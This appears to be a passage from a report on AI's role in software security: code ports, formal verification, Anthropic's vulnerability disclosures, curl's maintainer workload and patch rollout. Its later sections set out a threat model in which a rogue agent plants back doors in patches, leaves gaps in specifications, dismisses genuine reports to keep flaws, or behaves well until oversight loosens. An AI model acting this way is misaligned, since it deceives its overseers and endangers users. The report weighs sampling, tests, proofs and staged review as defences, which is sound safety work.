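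Most users had to wait for the first stable Rust version, Bun 1.4, which came out on 20 August (Bun, 2026), 98 days after the port was complete. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand, so AI made the porting step about 33 times faster. If a manual port had then needed the same 98 days before release, the whole job would have taken 463 days instead of 109, an overall speedup of only about four times. The true speedup may be somewhat higher, because the team also spent those months adding features, some of them unrelated to Rust.

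### GitHub's gradual port

GitHub took a slower approach with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Engineers and AI agents replaced one component at a time while the rest stayed in use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team published 135 releases along the way, so users never had to switch to a new program all at once. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026).

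| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Time to port | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Start to stable release | 15.6 weeks | 14.5 weeks, with releases throughout |
| Estimated time without AI | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for a year or two |

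Bun's port was nine times faster, but both projects took about the same time to reach ordinary users. GitHub checked its work as it went along, while Bun did much of its checking afterwards.

Stephen Toub, the engineer who led GitHub's port, spent about three weeks of working time on it. He estimated that it would have taken a year or two without AI (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*), which implies a speed-up of about 3.6 to 7 times. As with Bun, the estimate comes from the person who did the work.

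Teammates reviewed the changes, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The port is also weaker evidence about security than about speed, because TypeScript is already memory-safe and GitHub wanted Rust mainly so that other programs could run the software inside themselves, where it starts faster and uses less memory.

### Old code in C

Much of the software that defenders worry about is older than Bun and less well tested. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of it would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. The AI used for Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig, and the AI used for GitHub's port cost about 15 cents per line of Rust. These figures leave out salaries, testing and installation, so they are not directly comparable with the $1,000, but translation itself no longer seems to be the expensive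 part.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a programme on this scale in *The Great Refactor* (2025). A new organisation would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of critical open-source code in Rust by 2030. At Bun's price per line, the AI would cost about $31 million.

The US government's own effort, a programme called TRACTOR run by the military research agency DARPA, began earlier. It aims to translate C into Rust automatically, to the standard of a skilled Rust programmer (DARPA's *TRACTOR*). Wallach, who manages it, had the idea in December 2022. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and work started in June 2025, two and a half years after the idea. By the time of Wallach's 2026 talk, six teams had been tested only on small C programs written for the purpose, and it was too early to say which approach worked best.

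The teams are trying to combine older, rule-based translators with AI. The older translators reproduce the C program's behaviour closely, but the resulting Rust is long, hard to read and full of unsafe code. AI can write much better Rust, but Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, a description of one team's project, warns that AI alone also produces compiler errors and unpredictable mistakes. In the approach described in Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, the translator adds a line to each file that makes the compiler reject all unsafe code, then tries again until the file compiles or it runs out of attempts. But old C programs may still need to call the new code, and the connecting code often has to be unsafe.

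Wallach asks whether DARPA still needs TRACTOR now that general AI models translate code so well, and answers that showing two programs behave the same is harder than translating one into the other. Bun had a million checks that didn't depend on the language it was written in, but old programs often have few tests. Engineer's Codex similarly says that in ports generally, the old program serves as a specification for the new one, but agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour.

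Even for a tiny program, it can be unclear what counts as a faithful rewrite. One of Wallach's examples prints "Hello" followed by a name. If the user gives no name, the C version may crash, while a good Rust version prints the greeting without one. That is an improvement unless some other program relies on the crash to detect a missing name. An engineer might have to investigate hundreds of such differences in a water plant's control software.

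AI can help by running the old program on many inputs, recording what it does, and checking whether the new version does the same. This finds differences quickly, but it treats the old program's mistakes as correct, so somebody who knows the plant still has to decide which behaviour to keep.

Defenders can benefit without rewriting everything. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the parts of a program that read data from outside, such as a PDF or a web request. Attackers can send parsers any input, and hand-written ones in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80% of published vulnerabilities. A parser is also much smaller than the program around it, so porting it leaves fewer differences to investigate.

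### A small proof

Rust can guarantee that a program won't misuse memory, but not that it will behave correctly. Formal verification can guarantee correct behaviour. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it.

Suppose a hospital monitor stores alarms in a buffer until a nurse's screen can show them. The buffer can hold N alarms, where N is at least 1. A specification for adding an alarm might say:

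- If the buffer holds fewer than N alarms, the new one goes at the end and the others stay as they were, in the same order.
- If the buffer is full, it refuses the new alarm and nothing changes.

The code keeps the alarms in an array `a` with N slots, numbered from 0 to N − 1. The variable `h` is the slot of the oldest alarm, and `n` is the number of alarms stored. The "mod N" takes the code back to the first slot after the last.

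```
add(x):
    if n == N: return false
    a[(h + n) mod N] = x
    n = n + 1
    return true
```

If there are three alarms in four slots and the oldest is in slot 2, they occupy slots 2, 3 and 0. The next alarm goes into slot (2 + 3) mod 4, which is slot 1.

The proof starts by assuming that `h` is a valid slot number and that `n` is between 0 and N, and it has to show that both remain true after every call. If the buffer is full, the code returns before changing anything, as the second rule requires. If it isn't, the proof has to establish three facts:

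1. The code writes inside the array. Any whole number mod N is between 0 and N − 1, so this is always true.
2. The count stays within its limit. The code reaches the last steps only if n is less than N, so n + 1 is at most N.
3. The new alarm doesn't overwrite an old one. The old alarms are in slots (h + i) mod N, where i runs from 0 to n − 1. The new one could land on an old one only if n − i were a multiple of N. But n − i is at least 1 and less than N, so it can't be.

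Suppose a programmer types `n > N` instead of `n == N` in the first line. When the buffer is full, the code writes the new alarm over the oldest one. Rust would allow this because the write stays inside the array, but the proof checker would reject it because the second and third facts are no longer true when n equals N.

Testing might also find this mistake, but only if somebody tested a full buffer. The proof covers every size of buffer and every possible sequence of alarms.

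### What seL4 cost

The same method works for real software, but for a long time it took enormous effort. The best-known case is Drexler's example, the operating-system core seL4. *seL4* (2009), by Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, describes a core with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C.

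Designing and writing the core took about 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and 11 into the proof. The researchers estimated that a similar proof for a new core would take six person-years. They found 144 defects while proving the core correct, after testing and other methods had found only 16.

At a rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving a program the size of Bun correct would take nearly 700 person-years. Few organisations could consider this, so engineers mostly reserved formal verification for small, critical programs.

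### What AI can prove

Writing proofs is a good task for AI because a computer can check the result. The checker is a fairly small program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a step is wrong, the checker rejects the proof, however convincing it looks. An AI can therefore make thousands of failed attempts at little risk, and defenders can accept a proof from a model they don't trust.

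Reviewers still need to check what the model has proved. A model could get its code accepted by weakening the specification or adding an unproved assumption. Reviewers can prevent this by locking the specification before the model starts and having the proof checker list every assumption.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and asked general-purpose models to write code with a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny and 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust. Automated solvers fill in many of the small proof steps in both languages. The rate was 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the argument. On the simpler task of writing only the proof in Dafny, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

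Most of these tasks were short, self-contained programs. *VeruSAGE* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust systems that people had already verified. The best combination of model and tools completed over 80% of them, and over 90% of a separate set of proofs that human experts hadn't yet finished. *AutoVerus*, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, proved over 90% of 150 smaller tasks, more than half of them in under 30 seconds or with at most three calls to a model.

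If AI could do 80% of the work in a proof like seL4's, the human effort would fall from 11 person-years to 2.2, the same as it took to write the core. An 80% success rate may save less work than that, because the tasks a model fails are probably harder than average. But these results are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so the share left to people is probably smaller now.

### What a proof leaves to people

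A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so a program with a bad specification can be verified and still be useless. For example, if the alarm buffer's specification said only that the buffer must never hold more than N alarms, a program that discarded every alarm would pass verification.

Reading a specification takes less work than reading the proof. seL4's top-level specification had about 4,900 lines, compared with 200,000 in the proof. But readers have to notice what is missing from the specification, which is harder than checking what is there. The alarm buffer's specification, for example, leaves out how quickly the monitor must respond and what happens if two sensors add alarms at the same moment.

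A proof also depends on a model of the hardware. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler, the assembly code and the start-up code all worked correctly. Later work removed some of these assumptions, but real hardware can still behave in ways the model leaves out. Attacks such as Spectre, which became public in 2018, read secrets by measuring tiny differences in how long a processor's operations take, so a program can meet its specification and still leak secrets.

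The software around a verified program may not be verified. If a hospital runs an ordinary database on top of a verified operating-system core, the core can stop an attacker who breaks into the database from reaching other programs, but it can't protect the patient records in the database.

AI can also draft a specification from a program's manual and code, and explain it in plain language. It can then test the draft by making deliberately broken versions of the program. If a version that discards alarms still satisfies the specification, the specification is missing a requirement. Several models can also write specifications independently, so that people only have to study the places where the specifications differ.

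In 2025, AI models were far from reliable at writing specifications. On *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. Newer models should do better, and testing draft specifications against broken programs would catch many of the remaining errors.

The checker offers no protection against a deliberately flawed specification, though. A rogue agent that drafted one could leave out a property whose absence it hoped to exploit, and every proof based on that specification would still pass. Defenders can safely use proofs from a model they don't trust, but they need people or other models to examine its specifications.

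Some choices also depend on what the users want. Under the specification above, the software rejects new alarms when the buffer is full. A hospital might prefer to discard the oldest alarm, or to keep the most urgent ones. AI could list the options and prove that the code implements any of them, but someone responsible for patients would have to choose.

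## Human triage, review and sign-off

An AI can find a flaw overnight and often draft a patch too. But several people usually have to read the report and decide what to do about it, and the patch protects nobody until someone with authority over the software accepts it. In 2026 this human work replaced discovery as the main limit on how fast defenders could repair open-source software.

### From report to accepted patch

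Anthropic's scans of open-source projects show how a flaw is usually handled. Once an outside security firm or Anthropic has confirmed a possible flaw found by Claude, it checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report to the maintainers. The maintainers then assess the flaw themselves, agree on a fix, review it and merge it into the official code.

| Step | What it involves | Who answers for it |
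|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Trigger the flaw in a working copy of the program | The security firm or Anthropic |
| Judge severity | Decide whether an attacker could use the flaw and what harm would follow | The firm at first, then the maintainers |
| Check for duplicates | Search earlier reports and existing fixes | The firm and Anthropic, then the maintainers |
| Write to the maintainers | Send the evidence and agree on a pace | Anthropic or the firm |
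| Design the fix | Remove the flaw without breaking anything else | The maintainers, sometimes starting from a draft by Anthropic |
| Review | Look for mistakes and side effects | Other maintainers |
| Merge | Accept the change into the official code | A maintainer with permission to do so |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says a human researcher generally confirms each report before it goes out. Anthropic labels any draft patch with its origin, usually accepts the maintainers' view of severity, and tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. If a draft patch causes harm, the maintainers who merged it are still accountable to their users.

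*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described the same steps from the maintainers' side. Someone on curl's seven-person security team usually replied to a report within an hour. Assessing it took between a few hours and several days, and usually involved several people. If the vulnerability was real, the team worked out a first patch with the reporter, partly to make sure the team had understood the problem.

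The curl team put fixes for minor vulnerabilities straight into the public code, without mentioning security, so that they would get some testing before the next release. It held back fixes for serious ones until about 48 hours before a release, which gave attackers little time to study them. Since curl normally published a release every eight weeks, a fix that took an afternoon to write could wait nearly two months to reach users.

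### The Project Glasswing record

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. High- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases, which were still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

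Anthropic publishes two records of its progress, a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for all severities in May. Garrity compared the two records in September, and Anthropic (2026) updated both on 2 November.

| | 22 May | September | 2 November |
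|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers (dashboard) | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched (dashboard) | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Flaws marked as fixed (ledger) | – | 202 | 217 |

The two records disagree about how many flaws maintainers have patched. Garrity wondered whether AI had helped to compile the ledger without enough human checking. Delay could also explain the difference, because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

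How fast repair seems to be going depends on which record is used. Using the ledger, VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. According to the dashboard, maintainers patched 208 flaws in that time.

Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, but VulnCheck included unreported findings when it compared the fixes in the ledger with all of Claude's findings and called the result a "staggering failure". By November the security firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 findings after review and another 3,225 without it, which left roughly 28,000 candidates that no firm had reviewed and no maintainer had seen.

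Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, up from 6% in May. The other 4,458 would take more than three and a half years to patch at the autumn rate of about 100 a month, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the reports were recent and some describe problems that maintainers will decide not to fix.

All these figures cover only open-source software. They exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

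### Why maintainers had patched so few

In May, Anthropic said that more patches would soon follow, because many of its reports were still within the 90 days it allows before publishing a flaw. More patches did follow, but slowly. By late August, all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed 90 days. The September dashboard listed 421 patches, and even if all of them had fixed flaws from that group, nearly three-quarters of the group would still have had no known patch.

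Anthropic also expected to miss some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them and it has to use Claude to search for the unannounced ones. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of people who were already overloaded, and the later figures suggest that this overload was the main reason for the low patch count.

Anthropic's own backlog also grew. At first its researchers confirmed each flaw and wrote the patches by hand, and it brought in outside researchers as the number of findings rose. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October the company had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

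Anthropic responded by launching its scanner for open-source projects, which lets maintainers request a scan and triage the results themselves. It had already sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything at once. Anthropic later discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another and removed them from its totals. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Skipping the review saved Anthropic time, but some maintainers probably had to identify the duplicates themselves.

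Holding findings back until someone can review them also has drawbacks. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so confirming and reporting those flaws achieved little. An attacker could likewise find a flaw independently while it waits for review.

For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. A shorter deadline may persuade a company to assign more staff, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time. If the patch isn't ready, attackers will be able to read about the flaw before users have a fix.

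### curl under load

Stenberg (2026) said in October, in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that curl's maintainers took hours to days to assess each report, and that good reports took longer than bad ones. Once the maintainers had confirmed a problem, they could usually fix it quickly.

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week. During one stretch of October 2026 it received about 10 a day, roughly 20 times the earlier rate, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. If each report takes half a working day, 10 a day would occupy five people full time. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* gives 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, about as many as curl had confirmed in roughly the five years before September 2025.

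The maintainers have tried several ways to limit their workload. In February 2026 they stopped paying bug bounties, which had attracted many fabricated reports written by AI. In July they accepted no vulnerability reports so that they could rest, and they delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the reports waiting in August (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). In October they stopped working on reports for a few days to finish a release that fixed 24 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 16 October 2026).

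On 26 October, curl began handling all low- and medium-severity reports in public, while the most dangerous vulnerabilities remain private. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that each report still requires as much work, but more people can share it. The change also gives attackers a little longer to exploit the publicly reported flaws before users have the fix, which Stenberg regretted but saw no way to avoid.

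Curl's maintainers can't realistically ignore the reports. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that most reports now describe real problems. No law requires the maintainers to fix these problems, but some maintainers sell support to companies and have promised those customers secure releases.

AI-written patches have helped only a little so far. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 findings. Several came with proposed patches, and some of these were almost exactly right. More often, Stenberg says, somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The maintainers dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, but they hadn't yet looked at another 23 ordinary bugs from the same scan.

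### What triage costs

In his October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spends 30 minutes on each finding, reviewing them all takes 1,780 hours, or about 44 working weeks. Contrast put the cost of that review at $128,000, or about $72 an hour.

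Review therefore costs about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting the cost of any fixes. A free scan would cut the total by only 0.25 per cent. If AI did most of the checking and an engineer spent only five minutes on each finding, the labour would cost about $21,000.

Contrast assumes half an hour per finding, and the true figure could be much higher. If each finding took four hours, which is within the range Stenberg gives for curl, the review would cost just over $1 million and occupy eight people for most of a year.

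The engineer could limit the review to the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high severity, which would cost about $36,000. But this relies on the scan's ratings being accurate, and maintainers often disagree with Claude's ratings. An inflated rating wastes half an hour of the engineer's time, but a dangerous flaw could go unreviewed if it is rated too low.

### Volunteers and divided ownership

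Companies have patched their own software much faster than open-source maintainers have patched theirs. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its commercial scanner, Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the same date in May, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

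The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part, how serious the flaws were or how many remained unpatched. The 2,100 could be most of what the scanner found or a small fraction of it.

Firefox is better evidence. It is open source, yet Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in it in April 2026. Mozilla pays engineers who know the code, and it can run a scan, judge the results and approve the fixes itself, without having to persuade anyone outside the organisation that a report deserves attention.

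SecurityWeek reports that a person must approve any fix from Claude Security before deployment. Human sign-off alone doesn't explain the delay, which seems to depend more on whether that person knows the code and has time set aside for the job.

Many important projects have nobody on salary to do this work. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, notes that PHP, which runs nearly 70% of websites, depends on a few volunteers. Funding also varies greatly. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, but the credits pay for AI, and what maintainers mainly lack is time.

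People who report flaws can supply some of the missing labour. AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and its employees have contributed several dozen changes to the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg says the skilled people behind these findings helped curl identify and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever.

Divided ownership would cause delays even if every maintainer had a salary. Zorz reports that when an application contains many open-source components, each must be patched and released in sequence. Suppose a hospital's records system uses a document viewer, and the viewer uses an image library with a flaw. If each of the three owners takes two weeks to accept and release the change, the hospital's supplier will have a corrected product after six weeks, although the work itself may have taken only three afternoons.

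Volunteer labour and divided ownership explain much of the delay after a report reaches a project, but little of the delay before that, because most of Anthropic's 28,000 waiting candidates needed review by firms it was already paying. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but this would send more reports to maintainers who had already asked it to slow down.

### Cotra's dilemma

Letting AI make more of the decisions would also relieve the people in this process. The leading AI companies plan to give AI a growing role in their own safety work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, the researcher Ajeya Cotra said that people slow the work down if they check everything the AIs produce, but that if they don't, they "hand the AIs the power to take over".

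Software repair is an especially tempting target for a rogue agent. An agent trusted to patch curl, which runs on billions of devices, could hide a back door in a fix that users would then install themselves.

A person came close to doing this in 2024 with xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work for about two years and become a trusted maintainer before adding a back door. An engineer discovered it by chance while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

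Delegating triage is also risky, because an agent that can dismiss reports could reject a genuine one and keep the flaw for its own use. This risk is easier to guard against, since a second model from another developer can recheck every dismissed report at little cost.

Cotra's dilemma is hardest to escape when people must either check everything or check nothing. She mentions techniques that might let people rely on AI safely, including control techniques, which aim to limit the harm an untrusted AI can do. For patches, people can also reduce their checking gradually or replace some of it with automated checks.

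### Utah's staged oversight

A medical pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 shows how staged delegation can work. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of products applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

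Reviewing later saves the physician no work, but it takes the review off the critical path because patients no longer have to wait for it. Reviewing only a weekly sample then removes most of the work as well.

Similarly, maintainers could approve an AI's first 100 patches before merging them, then review the next 400 between merging and release. In a project like curl, which has several weeks between releases, the later reviews might cause no delay.

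A clean record at each stage gives only limited reassurance. If the physician finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because an AI with that rate would get through 100 cases without a mistake about one time in 20. After 500 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 60 bad patches in 10,000.

The pilot's task is also much more forgiving. A poor choice of acne cream affects one patient, who will often notice, while a bad patch can reach everyone who uses the program and stay hidden for years. More importantly, a good record shows that an AI is competent, but a rogue agent could behave perfectly for 500 patches because it knew oversight would then loosen.

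### Sampling, tests and proofs

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 patches a month and a proper review of each takes two hours. Reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 12 people. One person could review a random 5% in 100 hours.

Sampling works well for errors that recur. If 1% of the patches contain a mistake that reviewers would recognise, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and six months of samples have about a 95% chance. But if a rogue agent plants a single back door in otherwise honest work, the reviewers have only a 5% chance of choosing that patch. They must also choose the sample after the AI has submitted its work, because otherwise the AI could behave well only when it expected a review.

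Automated tests can run on every patch. The most useful one repeats the original attack, which should succeed on the old code and fail on the new. The project's existing tests then check that everything else still works. Together they catch many honest mistakes, provided the AI can't alter the tests.

However, a test can contain the same mistake it is supposed to catch. A test based on the scanner's one completely wrong report to curl would have passed a change that made the program less safe. Tests are also poor protection against deliberate deception. Billions of random tests would almost certainly miss a back door that opens only for one 16-character password.

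Reviewers can ask AI models from other developers to look for back doors. Outsiders already do something like this for curl. Stenberg says whenever the project announces fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions and similar mistakes. Several independent models are harder to fool than one, although they may share blind spots.

Proofs can go further, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting the AI. For a patch, the specification can sometimes be short. The fix for the FFmpeg flaw, for example, could make the decoder reject any frame with more than 65,535 slices. The specification would say that the new decoder must reject those frames and treat every other video exactly as the old one did. A proof of this would rule out a back door in the decoder's output. People would still have to check the specification, and the old decoder's other flaws would remain. Proving this about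 a large C program could take far more work than reading a patch of a few lines.

Maintainers can therefore save most of their attention for patches where a hidden change would do the most damage. They might accept a small fix to an isolated video decoder after it passes the tests and several models have reviewed it. A change to how a program checks passwords or installs its own updates should wait for review by someone who understands it, even when there is a queue.

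## Testing and installing fixes on running systems

A released patch protects only the machines that install it. Before that happens, other companies often have to repackage the patch, and administrators have to test it and find a time to apply it. Until they finish, attackers can still use the flaw.

### From a released patch to a protected machine

Few organisations get their software directly from its maintainers. A hospital might get it as part of a version of Linux, whose publisher turns the maintainers' code into a package. Many customers stay on old versions because a newer one would break something they rely on. Somebody then has to backport the patch, which means adapting it to fit the older code.

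In April 2026 cPanel, a company whose software manages web servers, confirmed a flaw that let attackers in without a password. It released updates for every supported version about 28 hours later. It also adapted the fix for five versions it no longer supported. Each needed its own adaptation and a full round of tests, according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026).

Administrators then test the patch, usually by installing it on a copy of their own systems and checking that everything still works. If it does, they wait for a maintenance window, a period when users can tolerate an interruption. They update a few machines, watch them, and gradually move on to the rest. They also keep the old version so they can roll back if something fails. Rolling back can be difficult if the update has changed the format of stored data, because the old version may not be able to read it.

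AI can greatly shorten the early stages. Backporting is similar to the translation work that AI did for Bun. Google's Chrome team uses one AI agent to propose several patches, a second to choose between them, and a third to write tests for every platform Chrome runs on, all before a person reviews the fix (Paganini, 2026, *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*). AI could also help a hospital work out which of its machines contain the affected software.

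The gradual rollout is harder to shorten, because some faults appear only when many machines run under real load. Suppose an update crashes one machine in a thousand each day. If administrators install it on 100 machines and watch for two days, they have only an 18% chance of seeing a crash. With 1,000 machines, the chance is 86%. They can learn faster by updating more machines at once, but then a bad update does more damage. Other faults appear only at certain times, such as during a payroll run at the end of the month.

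Realistic copies of a system, called digital twins, can reveal some of these faults earlier. Ee and Kraprayoon describe a US government programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals. One of its teams is building hospital-scale twins for testing. But a twin reproduces only what its builders knew about. When cPanel's partners ran its break-in detection tool on their own servers, it raised false alarms that had not come up in the company's tests.

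Suppose a hospital waits five days for a backported patch, tests it for ten, waits seven for a maintenance window and takes six to roll it out, for a total of 28 days. If AI makes the backporting and testing ten times faster, those two steps take 1.5 days instead of 15. The whole process still takes 14.5 days, which is less than twice as fast.

### The installation curve

Across many organisations, these delays produce a curve that falls quickly at first and then flattens. In the simplest model, half of the remaining machines update every h days. After t days, the share still unpatched is

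R = 2^(−t/h)

For 99% coverage, the unpatched share R has to fall to 0.01, which takes h × log₂(100), or about 6.6 half-lives. If the half-life h is 30 days, half the machines have the patch after 30 days, 90% after about 100 days, and 99% after about 199 days.

The speed at which fixes reach running systems varies widely. cPanel used automated tools to push its fix out, and over 98% of servers had an updated version within 13 days. WordPress, the software behind many websites, fixed a critical flaw in July 2026. *wp2shell* (2026), an article by the hosting company Falcon Internet, estimates that one in five affected sites was still unpatched five weeks later.

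Two larger datasets cover flaws that attackers are known to have used. The security company Qualys analysed more than a billion repair records and found that 35% of cases were still open after 28 days in 2025 (Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median repair took 87 days (Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

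| Systems | Progress | Implied half-life | Time to 99% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cPanel servers, 2026 | Over 98% within 13 days | 2.3 days or less | 15 days |
| WordPress sites, 2026 | About 80% after five weeks | 15 days | 100 days |
| Exploited flaws, Qualys, 2025 | 65% after 28 days | 18 days | 123 days |
| Exploited flaws, Moody's | 50% after 87 days | 87 days | 578 days |

The Qualys and Moody's figures differ partly because Qualys counts from the day the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited, while Moody's counts from the flaw's publication. The Moody's figures use data from February 2026, so they don't reflect any later changes.

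Network devices, such as the boxes that let staff connect from home, are among the worst cases. The telecoms company Verizon's 2025 annual study found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in these devices, and that the median time to fix them was 32 days, SecurityWeek reports.

Browsers should get fixes installed much faster because they update themselves. But Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) says a Chrome release with 247 security fixes would reach users "over the coming days/weeks", and an update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. This timing is too vague to calculate a half-life.

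There is little public data on how long industrial systems take to install patches, but their maintenance schedules suggest long delays. If a plant can install patches only during a yearly maintenance stop, a patch released at a random time waits six months on average, even if testing is already complete.

The simple model is also too optimistic about the last few machines. In the Qualys data, the curve levelled off with 9% of cases still open, or about 47 million. If a share c never gets the patch, the formula becomes

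R = c + (1 − c) × 2^(−t/h)

If 9% of cases are never fixed (c = 9%), the Qualys figures imply a half-life of about 15 days for the cases that people do fix. Coverage reaches 90% after about 100 days and never reaches 99%. Some of the rest are devices that nobody can update, so their owners would have to replace them.

These delays were getting worse even before the surge in flaws found by AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the organisations in Verizon's latest study had fully fixed 26% of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, while the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this to the growing number of flaws. Abbasi agrees that administrators weren't working less. They closed more cases than in any earlier year, but the total number of cases rose by 78%.

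Verizon suggests that the figures may show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on how fast organisations can fix flaws while people triage them, schedule the work and approve each change. Qualys sells automated repair, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But cPanel's result supports part of it, since coverage rose much faster when administrators didn't have to act on every server.

### How a patch helps attackers

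An attacker can compare a program before and after a patch, and the change often reveals the flaw. Open-source projects make this easier because their fixes usually appear in public code before users get a release. Google calls this delay the "patch gap" and says Chrome fixes typically take weeks to get from the public code to most users.

AI makes the comparison faster and reduces the skill it requires. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that keeping a flaw's details secret until a release is less useful because AI agents can turn public clues about the flaw into a working exploit.

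Sometimes a fix never reaches the released version. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security uses automated scans to look for projects that fixed a flaw in their development code but forgot to backport the fix to the version people use. Nisimi says the scans have returned thousands of results (Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). When a backport is missing, attackers can read about the flaw, but users have no patch to install.

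The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. On average, exploitation began three days after publication, and 71% of it began within a week (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). After three days, about 89% of machines would still be unpatched with a half-life of 18 days, compared with about 40% at cPanel's rate.

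AI doesn't yet seem to be behind most of these attacks. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked mentioned attackers using AI in their operations. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek says company boards mistake the real surge in AI finding vulnerabilities for a surge in exploitation, which "hasn't materialized".

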